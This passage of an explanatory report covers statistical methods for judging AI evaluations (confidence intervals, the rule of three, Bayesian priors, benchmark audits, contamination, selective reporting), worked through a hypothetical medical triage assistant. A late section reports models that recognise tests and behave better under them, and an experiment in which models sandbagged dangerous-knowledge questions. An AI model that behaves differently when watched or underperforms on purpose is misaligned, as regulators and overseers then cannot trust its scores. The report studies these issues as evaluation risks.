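The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, from 93.6% to 96.4%. If evaluators repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95% of the intervals they built this way would contain the true average. A regulator with a pass mark of 90% can therefore be fairly sure that the assistant clears it on cases of this kind, but a regulator with a pass mark of 95% can't tell from this test whether it does. Halving the width of the interval would take four times as many cases.

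The formula is unreliable for small groups of cases. Suppose 40 of the 1,000 patients are having heart attacks and the assistant gets all 40 right. Then $\bar s(1-\bar s)$ is zero and the interval has no width, which would imply certainty that the assistant never misses a heart attack. An exact calculation shows that this result is consistent with a miss rate of up to about 7%. The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies the formula for large samples, but *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against such intervals for tests with fewer than a few hundred items.

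A comparison between two scores needs its own interval. In the earlier example with 200 real patients, the assistant matched the expert panel in 176 cases and the median clinician matched it in 170. If the two results came from separate samples, the interval for the assistant's three-point lead would run from −3.7 to +9.7 points. Miller recommends analysing the difference on each case instead, since cases that are hard for one are often hard for the other, and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also favours paired comparisons. Suppose the assistant alone matched the panel in ten cases and the clinician alone matched it in four. The paired interval would then run from −0.6 to +6.6 points. This still includes zero, so the assistant could be slightly worse than the median clinician despite its higher score.

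### Cases that come in groups

The company may not have 1,000 separate pieces of evidence. It could have written 200 scenarios and made five versions of each by changing the patient's age, sex or wording. An assistant that misjudges one version will probably misjudge some of the others. Miller's solution is a clustered standard error, which allows for the correlation between cases in the same group. When every group has $m$ cases and the correlation between their scores is $\rho$, his formula reduces to multiplying the variance by what statisticians call the design effect:

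$$\mathrm{DEFF}=1+(m-1)\rho,\qquad \mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}}=\mathrm{SE}\times\sqrt{\mathrm{DEFF}}.$$

For 200 groups of five, the result depends heavily on the correlation:

| Correlation within groups | Design effect | Equivalent number of independent cases | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1,000 | 93.6% to 96.4% |
| 0.2 | 1.8 | 556 | 93.2% to 96.8% |
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 333 | 92.7% to 97.3% |
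| 1 | 5.0 | 200 | 92.0% to 98.0% |

Miller measured the effect using Anthropic's models. MGSM, a school mathematics test, has 250 questions, each in ten languages. Accounting for clustering raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points, which implies a correlation of about 0.3 between results on versions of the same question. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error tripled, so the questions carried about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. On a third test, it rose by only 10%. The correction is hard to guess in advance, and a regulator can calculate it only if the company provides the result for each case and a record of which cases belong together.

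### Benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy

NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) shows that the right interval depends on which accuracy the evaluator means. Benchmark accuracy covers only these 1,000 cases, so its only uncertainty comes from the system's inconsistency, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. If the triage assistant always gave the same advice for the same text, its benchmark accuracy would be exactly 95%. A regulator will nearly always want generalised accuracy, and an interval for that must also allow for chance in which cases were sampled. NIST finds that the usual formula gives a valid interval for generalised accuracy but one that is too wide for benchmark accuracy. It also notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without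 differing significantly in generalised accuracy.

Running each case several times helps to separate inconsistency from differences between cases. If evaluators run each of $n$ cases $K$ times, the variance of the average score is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu)=\frac{1}{n}\left(\mathrm{Var}(x)+\frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]}{K}\right),$$

where $x$ is the system's chance of success on a case and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of its results when it repeats that case. Imagine a consistent assistant that fails the same 50 cases every time, and an erratic one that has a 5% chance of failing any case on any run. Both average 95%. Five runs of each case leave the consistent assistant's standard error at 0.69 points but cut the erratic assistant's to 0.31. The two also pose different safety problems. Engineers can study the 50 cases that defeat the consistent assistant and perhaps find a pattern, whereas the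 erratic one could give any patient bad advice.

Keller and colleagues propose a more elaborate tool, the generalised linear mixed model. A simple version is

$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}}=a_j-d_i,\qquad d_i\sim N(0,\tau^2),$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the chance that system $j$ answers question $i$ correctly, $a_j$ is the system's ability and $d_i$ is the question's difficulty. The model is "mixed" because it estimates a fixed ability for each system while treating the difficulties as random draws from a wider population. Evaluators fit it to many systems at once, so every system's answers help to show how hard each question is. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) used models of the same family, with a random term for each prompt, because its evaluators had put the same prompts to systems repeatedly under different conditions.

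NIST tried the approach on 22 leading language models and three benchmarks. The estimates of generalised accuracy were similar to the simple averages but had narrower intervals. The approach also provided information that an average does not. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the systems. If the same is true of triage, clinicians may be poor at predicting which cases the assistant will get wrong.

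The narrower intervals require extra assumptions, such as that difficulties follow a bell curve, though NIST says evaluators can check some of these assumptions.

### The same accuracy at a different prevalence

What a score implies also depends on how common emergencies are. A simplified benchmark might test only whether the assistant can tell which patients need emergency care, with 500 emergencies among its 1,000 cases. If the assistant flags 475 of the emergencies, its sensitivity, the share of emergencies it catches, is 95%. If it also correctly reassures 475 of the other 500 patients, its specificity is 95% too, and 475 of its 500 alarms are true.

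Among people who consult the assistant at home, perhaps only 2% have an emergency. The share of alarms that are true, known as the positive predictive value, depends on this prevalence $\pi$:

$$\mathrm{PPV}=\frac{\text{sensitivity}\times\pi}{\text{sensitivity}\times\pi+(1-\text{specificity})(1-\pi)}=\frac{0.95\times0.02}{0.95\times0.02+0.05\times0.98}\approx 0.28.$$

In 10,000 conversations, the assistant would catch 190 of 200 emergencies and raise 490 false alarms. Only 28% of its alarms would be true, compared with 95% on the benchmark, although it is as good at its task as before and its accuracy is still 95%. To keep 95% of its alarms true at this prevalence, it would need a specificity of about 99.9%. Its reassurances would be wrong less often in use, about one time in 932 compared with one in 20 on the benchmark.

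Assistants with the same benchmark score can also behave very differently when the prevalence of emergencies changes. Each of the three assistants below would get 950 cases right on the balanced benchmark. The other columns describe 10,000 conversations that include 200 emergencies.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy in use | Missed emergencies | False alarms | True share of alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
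| 99% | 91% | 91.2% | 2 | 882 | 18% |
| 95% | 95% | 95.0% | 10 | 490 | 28% |
| 91% | 99% | 98.8% | 18 | 98 | 65% |

The assistant with the highest accuracy in use misses nine times as many emergencies as the one with the lowest. A program that reassured everybody would be 98% accurate but would miss every emergency. Companies should therefore report sensitivity and specificity separately, so that a reviewer who knows the prevalence in the intended setting can recalculate accuracy for it. The calculation is accurate only if both rates carry over from the benchmark, which they may not if real emergencies are described more vaguely than those written for the benchmark.

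### Rare failures and the rule of three

For the worst errors, a regulator needs an upper bound on how often they happen. Suppose the company runs $n$ independent cases and the assistant never gives lethal advice. If the chance of lethal advice is $p$ in each case, the probability of such a clean run is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

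$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}=\frac{2.996}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

The approximation works because $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. Testing 1,000 cases without a failure shows only that lethal advice occurs in fewer than about 3 conversations per 1,000. A service that handles a million conversations a year could still give up to about 3,000 lethal answers in that time. The company needs about 30,000 cases without a failure to lower the bound to 1 in 10,000, or about 47,000 if one failure occurs.

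The assistant also has to be much better than the bound to have a good chance of passing. If its true failure rate were exactly 1 in 10,000, it would have a 5% chance of completing 30,000 cases without a failure. Even at 1 in 100,000, it would fail the test about a quarter of the time.

A company can sometimes save work by testing only the cases in which the dangerous error can happen. Suppose lethal advice always consists of missing an emergency, and emergencies make up 2% of conversations. Instead of testing a random sample of 30,000 conversations, which would contain about 600 emergencies, the company could test 600 emergencies directly. If the assistant missed none, the rule of three would bound its miss rate at 0.5% of emergencies, which is 1 in 10,000 conversations overall. This cuts the testing by a factor of 50, but the regulator has to trust the 2% figure, the selection of emergencies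 and the assumption that no other kind of case can end in lethal advice.

### Limits on demonstrating very high reliability

Engineers who certify aircraft and nuclear plants ran into this problem decades ago. A common requirement for critical aircraft systems is fewer than $10^{-9}$ catastrophic failures per hour. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that even this rate implies about a 10% chance of one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. The requirement is therefore reasonable, but it is difficult to show that a system meets it.

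In the same year, Butler and Finelli calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how long engineers would have to test a system that fails with probability $10^{-9}$ on a ten-hour flight. On average, they would wait more than a million years for a single failure, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once. Finding and fixing bugs, then extrapolating the improvement, doesn't shorten the testing enough. Using data from six experimental programs, Butler and Finelli estimated that it would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to find the last bug that must be fixed to reach that failure rate.

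Another way round the problem is to have several separately written programs vote on each answer. If their failures were independent, three programs that each fail once in a million runs would almost never fail together. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared errors than independent failures would produce. Littlewood and Strigini add that even programs built entirely separately will tend to fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are harder than others.

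The triage company would face the same difficulty if it added another AI model to check the assistant. Suppose each model misses 5% of emergencies. If their errors were independent, both models would miss 0.25% of emergencies. If instead 10% of emergencies are atypical, and each model misses half of those and none of the rest, each still misses 5% overall. But both now miss 2.5%, ten times as many, even if their errors are independent among the atypical cases.

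Littlewood and Strigini also asked what a clean record implies about the future. For an observer who starts with no useful knowledge of the failure rate, they derived the probability that a system which has run for a time $t_0$ without failure will run for a further time $t$:

$$R(t)=\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

If a system has run for 1,000 hours without failure, the chance that it will run for another 1,000 without failure is one half. By the same reasoning, if the triage assistant had completed 30,000 conversations without giving lethal advice, it would have only about a 3% chance of completing the next million without doing so.

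*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars have no higher a death rate, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, it would need to observe about 96 deaths. At the human rate, this would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries and crashes are far more common than deaths, so a few million miles without one would be enough to show that their rates are no higher than for human drivers.

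The 400-year figure depends on the size of the fleet. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion, noted that 100,000 cars driven for an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover the same distance in 14 years. But a company can put that many cars on the road only if someone has already judged them safe enough. Much of the evidence about very rare failures can therefore come only from deployment. Later sections cover the driving records.

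A triage assistant is easier to test than an aircraft or a car. Butler and Finelli allowed an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but can be tested quickly, and a chat program can work through written cases much faster than patients would supply them. In *"Validation of ultra-high dependability…" – 20 years on*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observe that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible, so other doubts now matter more, including whether the marking procedure can be trusted. They also reject the fixed numerical limits that readers had attributed to their earlier paper. What anyone can demonstrate depends on the system, the evidence available and how much confidence the decision requires. For the triage company, a bound of 1 in 10,000 is feasible but expensive. If a clinician needed three minutes to mark each case, 30,000 cases would take 1,500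 hours.

### How prior beliefs change the amount of testing

The rule of three uses only the test results, but a reviewer may have other evidence. Suppose the company has put a simple fixed rule in front of the language model, so that anyone who reports chest pain or sudden weakness is told to call an ambulance, and engineers have checked the rule thoroughly. In Bayesian statistics, a reviewer can express such knowledge as a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates before testing, and then update it with the results. But a full prior assigns a probability to every possible rate. Few reviewers could justify all that detail, and it can determine the answer when a test produces no failures.

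Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use conservative Bayesian inference, in which the reviewer states only beliefs she can defend. For example, she might be 90% confident that the failure rate is no higher than some engineering goal $\varepsilon$. Infinitely many priors fit this belief. The method finds the one that gives the least support to the claim she wants to make, that the rate is below a looser bound $p$.

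When the test has produced no failures, the worst case is easy to describe. It puts her 90% exactly at $\varepsilon$, the highest rate that meets the goal, and the other 10% just above $p$. A system just above $p$ is unacceptable, but of all the unacceptable systems it is the most likely to survive testing. If $\theta$ is her prior confidence, her confidence after $n$ clean cases is at least

$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n+(1-\theta)(1-p)^n}.$$

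For the triage assistant, let the bound be 1 in 10,000 and the engineering goal 1 in 100,000. The number of clean cases needed for 95% confidence then depends on the reviewer's starting point:

| Prior confidence that the goal is met | Clean cases needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 57,100 |
| 50% | 32,700 |
| 70% | 23,300 |
| 90% | 8,300 |
| 95% | 0 |

The rule of three requires 30,000 cases. A reviewer who starts with 90% confidence needs little more than a quarter of that number, a sceptic needs nearly twice that number, and someone who starts with 95% confidence needs no test. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for cars designed to be 100 times safer than human drivers. To show that the cars were at least as safe as humans, a company would need 69 million miles without a death if it started with 90% confidence and 476 million if it started with 10%, compared with 275 million by Kalra and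 Paddock's method. Classical 95% confidence means that a system worse than the bound would have had at most a 5% chance of passing, whereas Bayesian 95% confidence is the probability that the system is good enough, given the test and the prior belief.

The reviewer therefore has to justify the 90%. Littlewood and Strigini calculate how much confidence a company's track record can support. If a development method has succeeded in all of $n$ earlier projects, and the observer began with no opinion of it, the probability that it will succeed next time is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. To reach 90%, the company would need eight earlier assistants, all of them successful. By the rule of three, showing that one of them had met the goal of 1 in 100,000 would have taken 300,000 cases without a failure. A simple safety rule that engineers can check completely is probably a better basis for strong prior confidence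 than the reputation of the company or its language model.

The method can also require much more testing than the classical method once failures occur. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, with 43 deaths on record and 90% prior confidence, the company needs 79 billion miles instead of 5 billion. No amount of testing without failures will support a bound tighter than the engineering goal, because the reviewer has stated no belief about rates below it.

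Updates create a further problem for products that change often. Suppose a car has driven the 69 million miles needed for approval, and the company then releases a new version. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the old miles count in full. If she is 99% sure, the new version needs another 19 million miles, and if she is 80% sure, it needs 170 million. That last figure is more than the 69 million the old version needed from scratch because her 90% confidence that the car met the engineering goal was about the old version. It carries over to the new version only if that version is no worse, and she is only 80% sure of that.

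Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, stress that a prior is conservative only relative to a particular claim. The worst-case prior for a bound on the failure rate differs from the worst-case prior for the chance of a year without failure, and an assessor who uses one in place of the other may end up too optimistic. They also report earlier work in which small departures from independence between tests had a large effect. In an extreme example from *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), where tests may be correlated and the prior evidence is weak, a longer run without failures can reduce an assessor's conservative confidence, since a system that isn't quite good enough could also pass many tests in a row.

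Missing detail can also mislead. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a safety monitor whose log records that it failed but not whether it raised a false alarm or missed a danger. In one scenario, an assessor has a belief only about the overall failure rate, and the monitor fails once. If she knows the type of failure, her conservative confidence drops to zero and no number of later successes restores it, because her beliefs allow that an acceptable monitor would almost never fail in that way. If the log omits the type, the same calculation lets her confidence recover, but only because she has less information. Salako and Muhammad show that she can avoid the permanent collapse if she can justify a minimum rate for each type of error. The triage company's logs should therefore distinguish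 missed emergencies from false alarms.

### What more cases cannot fix

A larger sample reduces only the error that comes from random sampling. Suppose the assistant is right 95% of the time on textbook cases and 88% of the time on messages from real patients. With 1,000 textbook cases, the interval runs from 93.6% to 96.4%. With 100,000, it runs from 94.9% to 95.1%. Both intervals estimate accuracy on textbook cases, and neither contains the 88% that the regulator needs to know. Littlewood and Strigini make the same point about conventional software, whose reliability can vary greatly from one site to another. They knew of no way to convert a result from one environment into a prediction for a different one.

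Adding more questions from the same source doesn't solve the problem of leaked test questions. Hidden test sets, which the FDA has suggested, would help. In July 2026 NIST launched a programme that tests models on datasets their developers cannot access, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

The calculations also assume that the marking is correct, but errors in the reference answers can easily outnumber the failures an evaluator is looking for. If 1% of the reference answers are wrong, a test of 30,000 questions contains about 300 wrong reference answers, while an assistant that gives lethal advice once in 10,000 conversations would do so about three times in a test of that size.

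Finally, the rule of three assumes that the assistant stays the same and that its cases are independent. An unannounced update to the underlying language model can make an old test irrelevant, however large it was. Links between cases are harder to spot. If all 30,000 cases came from one hospital, they might never include a complaint that is common elsewhere, and another 30,000 from the same hospital would probably omit it too.

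## Audits of benchmarks: whether the tests measure what regulators need

A company can run enough independent cases to get a narrow interval and still have tested the wrong thing. Checking for this requires examining the benchmark itself, which a growing number of researchers have done since 2023.

### How designers justify their tests

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed the construct validity of 445 language-model benchmarks. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences and kept the 2,189 whose titles or abstracts mentioned both benchmarks and language models. A small language model screened out most of the irrelevant papers, and 29 experts accepted 445 of the remaining 522. For each benchmark, a reviewer recorded what the designers said they were measuring, how they chose the tasks, how they scored the answers and how they supported their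 claims.

| What the designers did | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined the property they wanted to measure | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the test measures it | 53.4% |
| Compared results with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Compared the test with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Chose at least some items by random sampling | 17.1% |
| Reported uncertainty or ran statistical tests | 16.0% |
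| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

Even among the benchmarks with a definition, 47.8% targeted a property whose definition is contested, such as harmlessness.

The figure for random sampling casts doubt on the error bars in the previous section, which treat test items as random draws from a wider population. At least 27% of the benchmarks relied, wholly or partly, on material that was easy to obtain. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. The exam uses numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a model's score would not predict how well it handles larger numbers. Textbook triage cases could have the same flaw, since textbook authors tend to pick patients whose symptoms illustrate the diagnosis.

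The percentages are approximate. Two reviewers independently coded only 46 of the papers, and their agreement was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The sample also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review or that appeared in specialist journals, probably including many medical ones. The reviewers could record only what designers reported. A test may be valid even if nobody has argued that it is, but a regulator who receives its score then has to make that argument.

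### How a benchmark can mislead its user

*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, reviews about 110 papers from 2014 to 2024 that criticise benchmarking. It sorts the criticisms into nine groups: poor documentation of data, weak construct validity, neglect of the social setting, narrow scope, commercial pressure, gaming, trust based on popularity, saturation, and unforeseeable risks. The team works at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, but does not speak for the Commission.

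The review gathered papers by following citations outwards from one well-known critique, and it excluded papers that mainly presented or applied a benchmark. It therefore lists known faults but can't show how common each one is. Some of the faults would matter a great deal to a medical regulator. One model detected collapsed lungs in X-rays with high accuracy, but it had learned to spot chest drains, which are used to treat the condition and appeared in most of the positive images. When researchers removed the images with drains, the model's performance fell by more than 20%. Another group compared the tasks for which clinicians wanted AI with the available clinical benchmarks and found no benchmarks for the most urgently requested tasks.

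Eriksson and colleagues conclude that benchmarks are not yet fit to be the only or main assurance of safety, and that regulators need a standard way of judging which ones to trust. McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, offer a candidate, which they call BenchRisk. They went through the documentation of 26 benchmarks and listed 57 ways in which a benchmark could mislead someone deciding whether to use a model, together with 196 countermeasures. Each failure has a severity $s$ between 0 and 1 and starts with a likelihood of 1, the worst case. If a countermeasure $m$ cuts the severity by a fraction $a_m$ and the likelihood by a fraction $b_m$, the benchmark earns

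$$\text{points}=s-s\prod_m(1-a_m)(1-b_m).$$

For example, developers who can run a test as often as they like can tune their systems to it. McGregor and colleagues give this failure a severity of 0.8. Restricting access to the test cuts its likelihood by 70%, which leaves a risk of 0.24 and earns 0.56 points.

The rescaled totals run from 0 to 100 on each of five dimensions: longevity (whether the test keeps its value over time), correctness, comprehensiveness, consistency and intelligibility. AILuminate, a safety benchmark, had the highest average, 74. MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions in 57 subjects, averaged 40 and scored only 11 for longevity. Most of the benchmarks scored badly on longevity because academics publish their test data so that others can replicate the results, and developers can then train on it. Sixteen of the 26 benchmarks had no measures against the risk that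 the task is too broad for any set of questions to cover.

The scores warrant some caution because the severities and reductions are expert estimates. When five of the researchers separately scored one benchmark, all five agreed on only 117 of the 196 countermeasures. BenchRisk researchers also helped write three of the benchmarks they scored, including AILuminate. In future, they intend to accept designers' statements about their countermeasures without asking for proof. A regulator would probably find the list of failures more useful than the scores. She could use it to ask the triage company who wrote its cases, whether a language model helped, and how many times the company ran the test before reporting 95%.

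### Mapping 194,955 questions to the EU Code

A well-designed benchmark may be irrelevant to the risks that a law names. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) compared popular benchmarks with 13 capabilities and nine propensities taken from the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models. Capabilities are things a model can do, such as hacking, and propensities are things it tends to do, such as inventing facts.

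They listed 23 benchmarks from the public documentation of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, and chose five whose questions seemed most likely to bear on the Code's categories. They left out tests of pure coding or mathematical skill. They added a sixth benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of very hard questions written by experts. Five researchers then labelled a sample of 597 questions with every category each question tested. Three language models labelled the same sample. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the researchers best, so it was used to label all 194,955 questions. Its chance-corrected agreement with the researchers was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities.

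The main results were that 61.6% of questions concerned hallucination and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. These are averages in which all six benchmarks count equally, whatever their size. The published counts show what lies behind them:

| Benchmark | Questions | Labelled hallucination | Labelled unreliable performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 115,700 | 77% | 24% |
| BBQ (social bias) | 58,492 | 7% | 1% |
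| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 10,962 | 83% | 7% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed difficult tasks) | 6,511 | 36% | 73% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 74% | 74% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 790 | 93% | 7% |
| Average of the six | | 61.6% | 31.2% |
| All questions pooled | 194,955 | 55% | 18% |

A question can have several labels, so the shares can add up to more than 100%.

Five categories had no questions: evading human oversight, self-replication or self-modification, automating AI research, colluding with other AI systems, and harmful conflict with them. Several others had almost none. The model identified five questions on autonomy, 17 on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and 31 on offensive hacking. Prandi and colleagues conclude that public benchmarks cannot by themselves provide the evidence the Code requires.

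### How far to trust the mapping

The 61.6% depends on a very broad view of what counts as a test of hallucination. A wrong answer to a factual question is false information, so the model labelled most of MMLU as a test of hallucination. Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that this confuses not knowing an answer with making one up. Only TruthfulQA, the smallest of the six benchmarks, is designed to provoke falsehoods. MMLU's test set has about 14,000 questions, so most of the 115,700 counted for MMLU appear to be practice material distributed with it.

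Some labels look plainly wrong. The model labelled 1,852 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam as testing a tendency to use capabilities harmfully. It is hard to see how most questions in an academic exam could reveal such a tendency, though Prandi and colleagues take the result as a sign of the exam's forward-looking design. The model also gave the hallucination label to exactly 1,852 questions, which suggests that it attached the same set of labels to question after question. The validation was unlikely to reveal this, because only 30 of the 597 questions that the researchers labelled came from this exam.

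Prandi and colleagues then grouped the categories under the Code's four systemic risks, and reported 88.2% coverage for harmful manipulation and 0.4% for loss of control. They had to decide which categories belonged to which risk, because the Code doesn't specify this. They counted every hallucination question towards manipulation, even an exam question about anatomy. They also added up labels, so a question with two relevant labels counted twice.

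The zeros are more believable than the percentages, though the labelled sample can't establish that they are true zeros. Even if the researchers found no question on evading oversight among their 597, by the rule of three there could be up to nearly 1,000 in the whole collection. The content of the benchmarks is better evidence, because exam questions, everyday puzzles and tests of stereotyping are unlikely to show whether a model would copy itself to another server.

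But the zeros describe only six public benchmarks, and evaluators also use other tests. Prandi and colleagues list SecureBio, a biological-risk test used by OpenAI and Anthropic, but did not analyse it. They also acknowledge that developers commission confidential evaluations from specialists such as METR and Apollo. Other researchers have since built tests in which a model acts as an agent, such as *EU-Agent-Bench*, which checks agents' behaviour against EU legal norms. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) describes a public website that sorts benchmark results by systemic risk and names the benchmarks behind each score.

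Prandi and colleagues reply that confidential tests support their argument, since the public can't hold a company to account using results it never sees. That is a fair point about the public, but for a regulator who can demand the confidential results, the zeros are mainly a list of what to ask for.

The method would also work for medical devices. Labelling the triage company's 1,000 cases with the FDA's ten proposed elements would show which elements the benchmark leaves out.

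### Contamination, saturation and selective reporting

A benchmark that once measured the right thing can lose its value through contamination, which occurs when a model's training data includes the test questions or close variants of them. Eriksson and colleagues describe an example from 2023, in which GPT-4 regularly solved easy problems from a programming website if they dated from before 5 September 2021, but solved none of the easy problems added later. They also cite a study in which the developers of only nine out of 30 models reported how much their training data overlapped with the tests.

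A more recent case is SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can repair real software. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that scores on it increasingly reflected exposure to the relevant code in training. OpenAI also found that many of the tasks models often failed had faulty marking that rejected working solutions. Exposure raises scores and faulty marking lowers them, so nobody can tell from a score alone whether it is too high or too low.

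Suppose 300 of the 1,000 cases in the triage benchmark had appeared online and the assistant had memorised their answers. It would then have got 650 of the other 700 right, or 92.9%. The company could report this figure only if it knew which 300 cases to exclude.

Saturation is the loss of a benchmark's power to tell the best systems apart. Akhtar and colleagues measured it in 60 benchmarks by comparing the gap between the best and fifth-best scores, $s_1$ and $s_5$, with the standard error of that gap:

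$$S=\exp\left[-\left(\frac{s_1-s_5}{\mathrm{SE}}\right)^2\right].$$

The saturation index, which is near 1 when the leading scores are too close to separate, was 0.7 or more for 29 of the 60 benchmarks. Saturation affected 54.5% of benchmarks over five years old and 42.9% of those under two, but the trend with age was not statistically significant.

The figure of 29 depends on an unusual way of calculating the standard error. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues treated each test as if it had only the square root of its actual number of questions. Suppose the best triage assistant scores 95% on 1,000 cases and the fifth-best scores 93%. Treating the 1,000 cases as 32 gives a saturation index of 0.89, which is high, while using all 1,000 gives 0.03, which is low. When Akhtar and colleagues recalculated the index using the actual number of questions, the order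 of the benchmarks stayed much the same, but only 18% remained in the same saturation band. Their ranking is therefore more reliable than the claim that nearly half the benchmarks are saturated.

Saturation also matters less to a regulator than to a researcher. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) models a question's contribution to a benchmark as $\phi(\theta-c)(1-z)$, where $\theta$ is the question's difficulty, $c$ is the ability of the best systems, $z$ is how far the question has leaked or developers have tuned their systems to it, and $\phi$ is largest when difficulty and ability match. A question that every leading system answers correctly therefore contributes almost nothing. That is right for ranking systems, but a regulator would still want to test a textbook heart attack case, because an assistant that missed it should not be on sale. A saturated benchmark can serve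 as a minimum requirement, provided that its questions have not leaked and its answers are correct.

In selective reporting, each score may be accurate, but the company chooses which ones to publish. Suppose the triage company builds ten versions of its assistant, each truly 94% accurate, tests each on a separate set of 1,000 cases and reports only the best result. On average, that result will be about 95.2%. The extra 1.2 percentage points are due to chance, but a reader who doesn't know about the other nine versions will attribute them to the assistant's quality.

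Outsiders rarely see unpublished results, but Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, measured how easily selective reporting could go unnoticed. They collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. In 181 cases, several organisations had reported the same measure for the same model, and in 94 of these the scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold. In 96.5% of cases, the published record lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test, such as the limit on answer length.

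These figures don't prove that developers hide bad results. Different settings can explain a difference of 5%, and some details may have been lost when the researchers merged their sources. But when only one party has reported a score and nobody else can repeat the test, a regulator can't tell from the published record whether the score was selectively reported. She would have to ask the company for a log of every run.

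### Models that recognise a test

Some recent models can recognise when someone is testing them. If they behave differently as a result, their scores are weaker evidence of how they will behave in use. Suppose a model recognises 80% of test cases as tests and answers 99% of those safely, but answers only 90% of the other cases safely. It will score 97.2%. Real users' messages will seldom look like tests, so the model will answer close to 90% of them safely. A larger test of the same kind would not reveal the difference.

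The concern with tests of dangerous abilities is that a model will perform worse than it could. Eriksson and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which researchers instructed leading models to underperform on questions about dangerous knowledge, and the models did so while maintaining their scores on harmless questions. The experiment shows that a developer could arrange such a result. It doesn't show that a model would underperform unprompted, but the score would mislead a regulator in either case.

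A model may detect that it is being tested and still behave as usual, so detection alone doesn't make a score worthless. Evaluators can compare its behaviour on cases it appears to identify as tests with its behaviour on other cases, though a model can detect a test without giving any sign of it. Tests that use real inputs are harder to distinguish from actual use, which is another reason to value a shadow deployment for the triage assistant.

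### Secret tests, evaluation cards and thresholds fixed in advance

Esposito and Zhang, like the FDA, suggest keeping test questions secret to guard against contamination. They would have independent bodies maintain protected pools of questions and publish only the procedures. They argue that private companies will spend too little on such pools because good tests benefit everyone, not only the company that pays for them. This conclusion follows from the assumptions of their economic model and is not evidence about whether secrecy works.

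The little evidence on secrecy is mixed. McGregor and colleagues compared seven benchmarks and found that scores rose more slowly on the private version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, than on the others. They consider seven too few for a conclusion. Akhtar and colleagues found no difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, but only four of their 60 were private. Saturation is also a poor way to judge secrecy, because scores will bunch near the top of even an accurate secret test if systems really improve. A better experiment would give the same models public questions and equally difficult secret ones, and compare the scores.

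Keeping the questions secret also prevents outside researchers from finding wrong answers or unrepresentative cases in them. The body that keeps the questions could let independent clinicians inspect them and publish old questions once it has replaced them. It would also have to limit how often each company takes the test, since a company that can try repeatedly will learn what raises its score.

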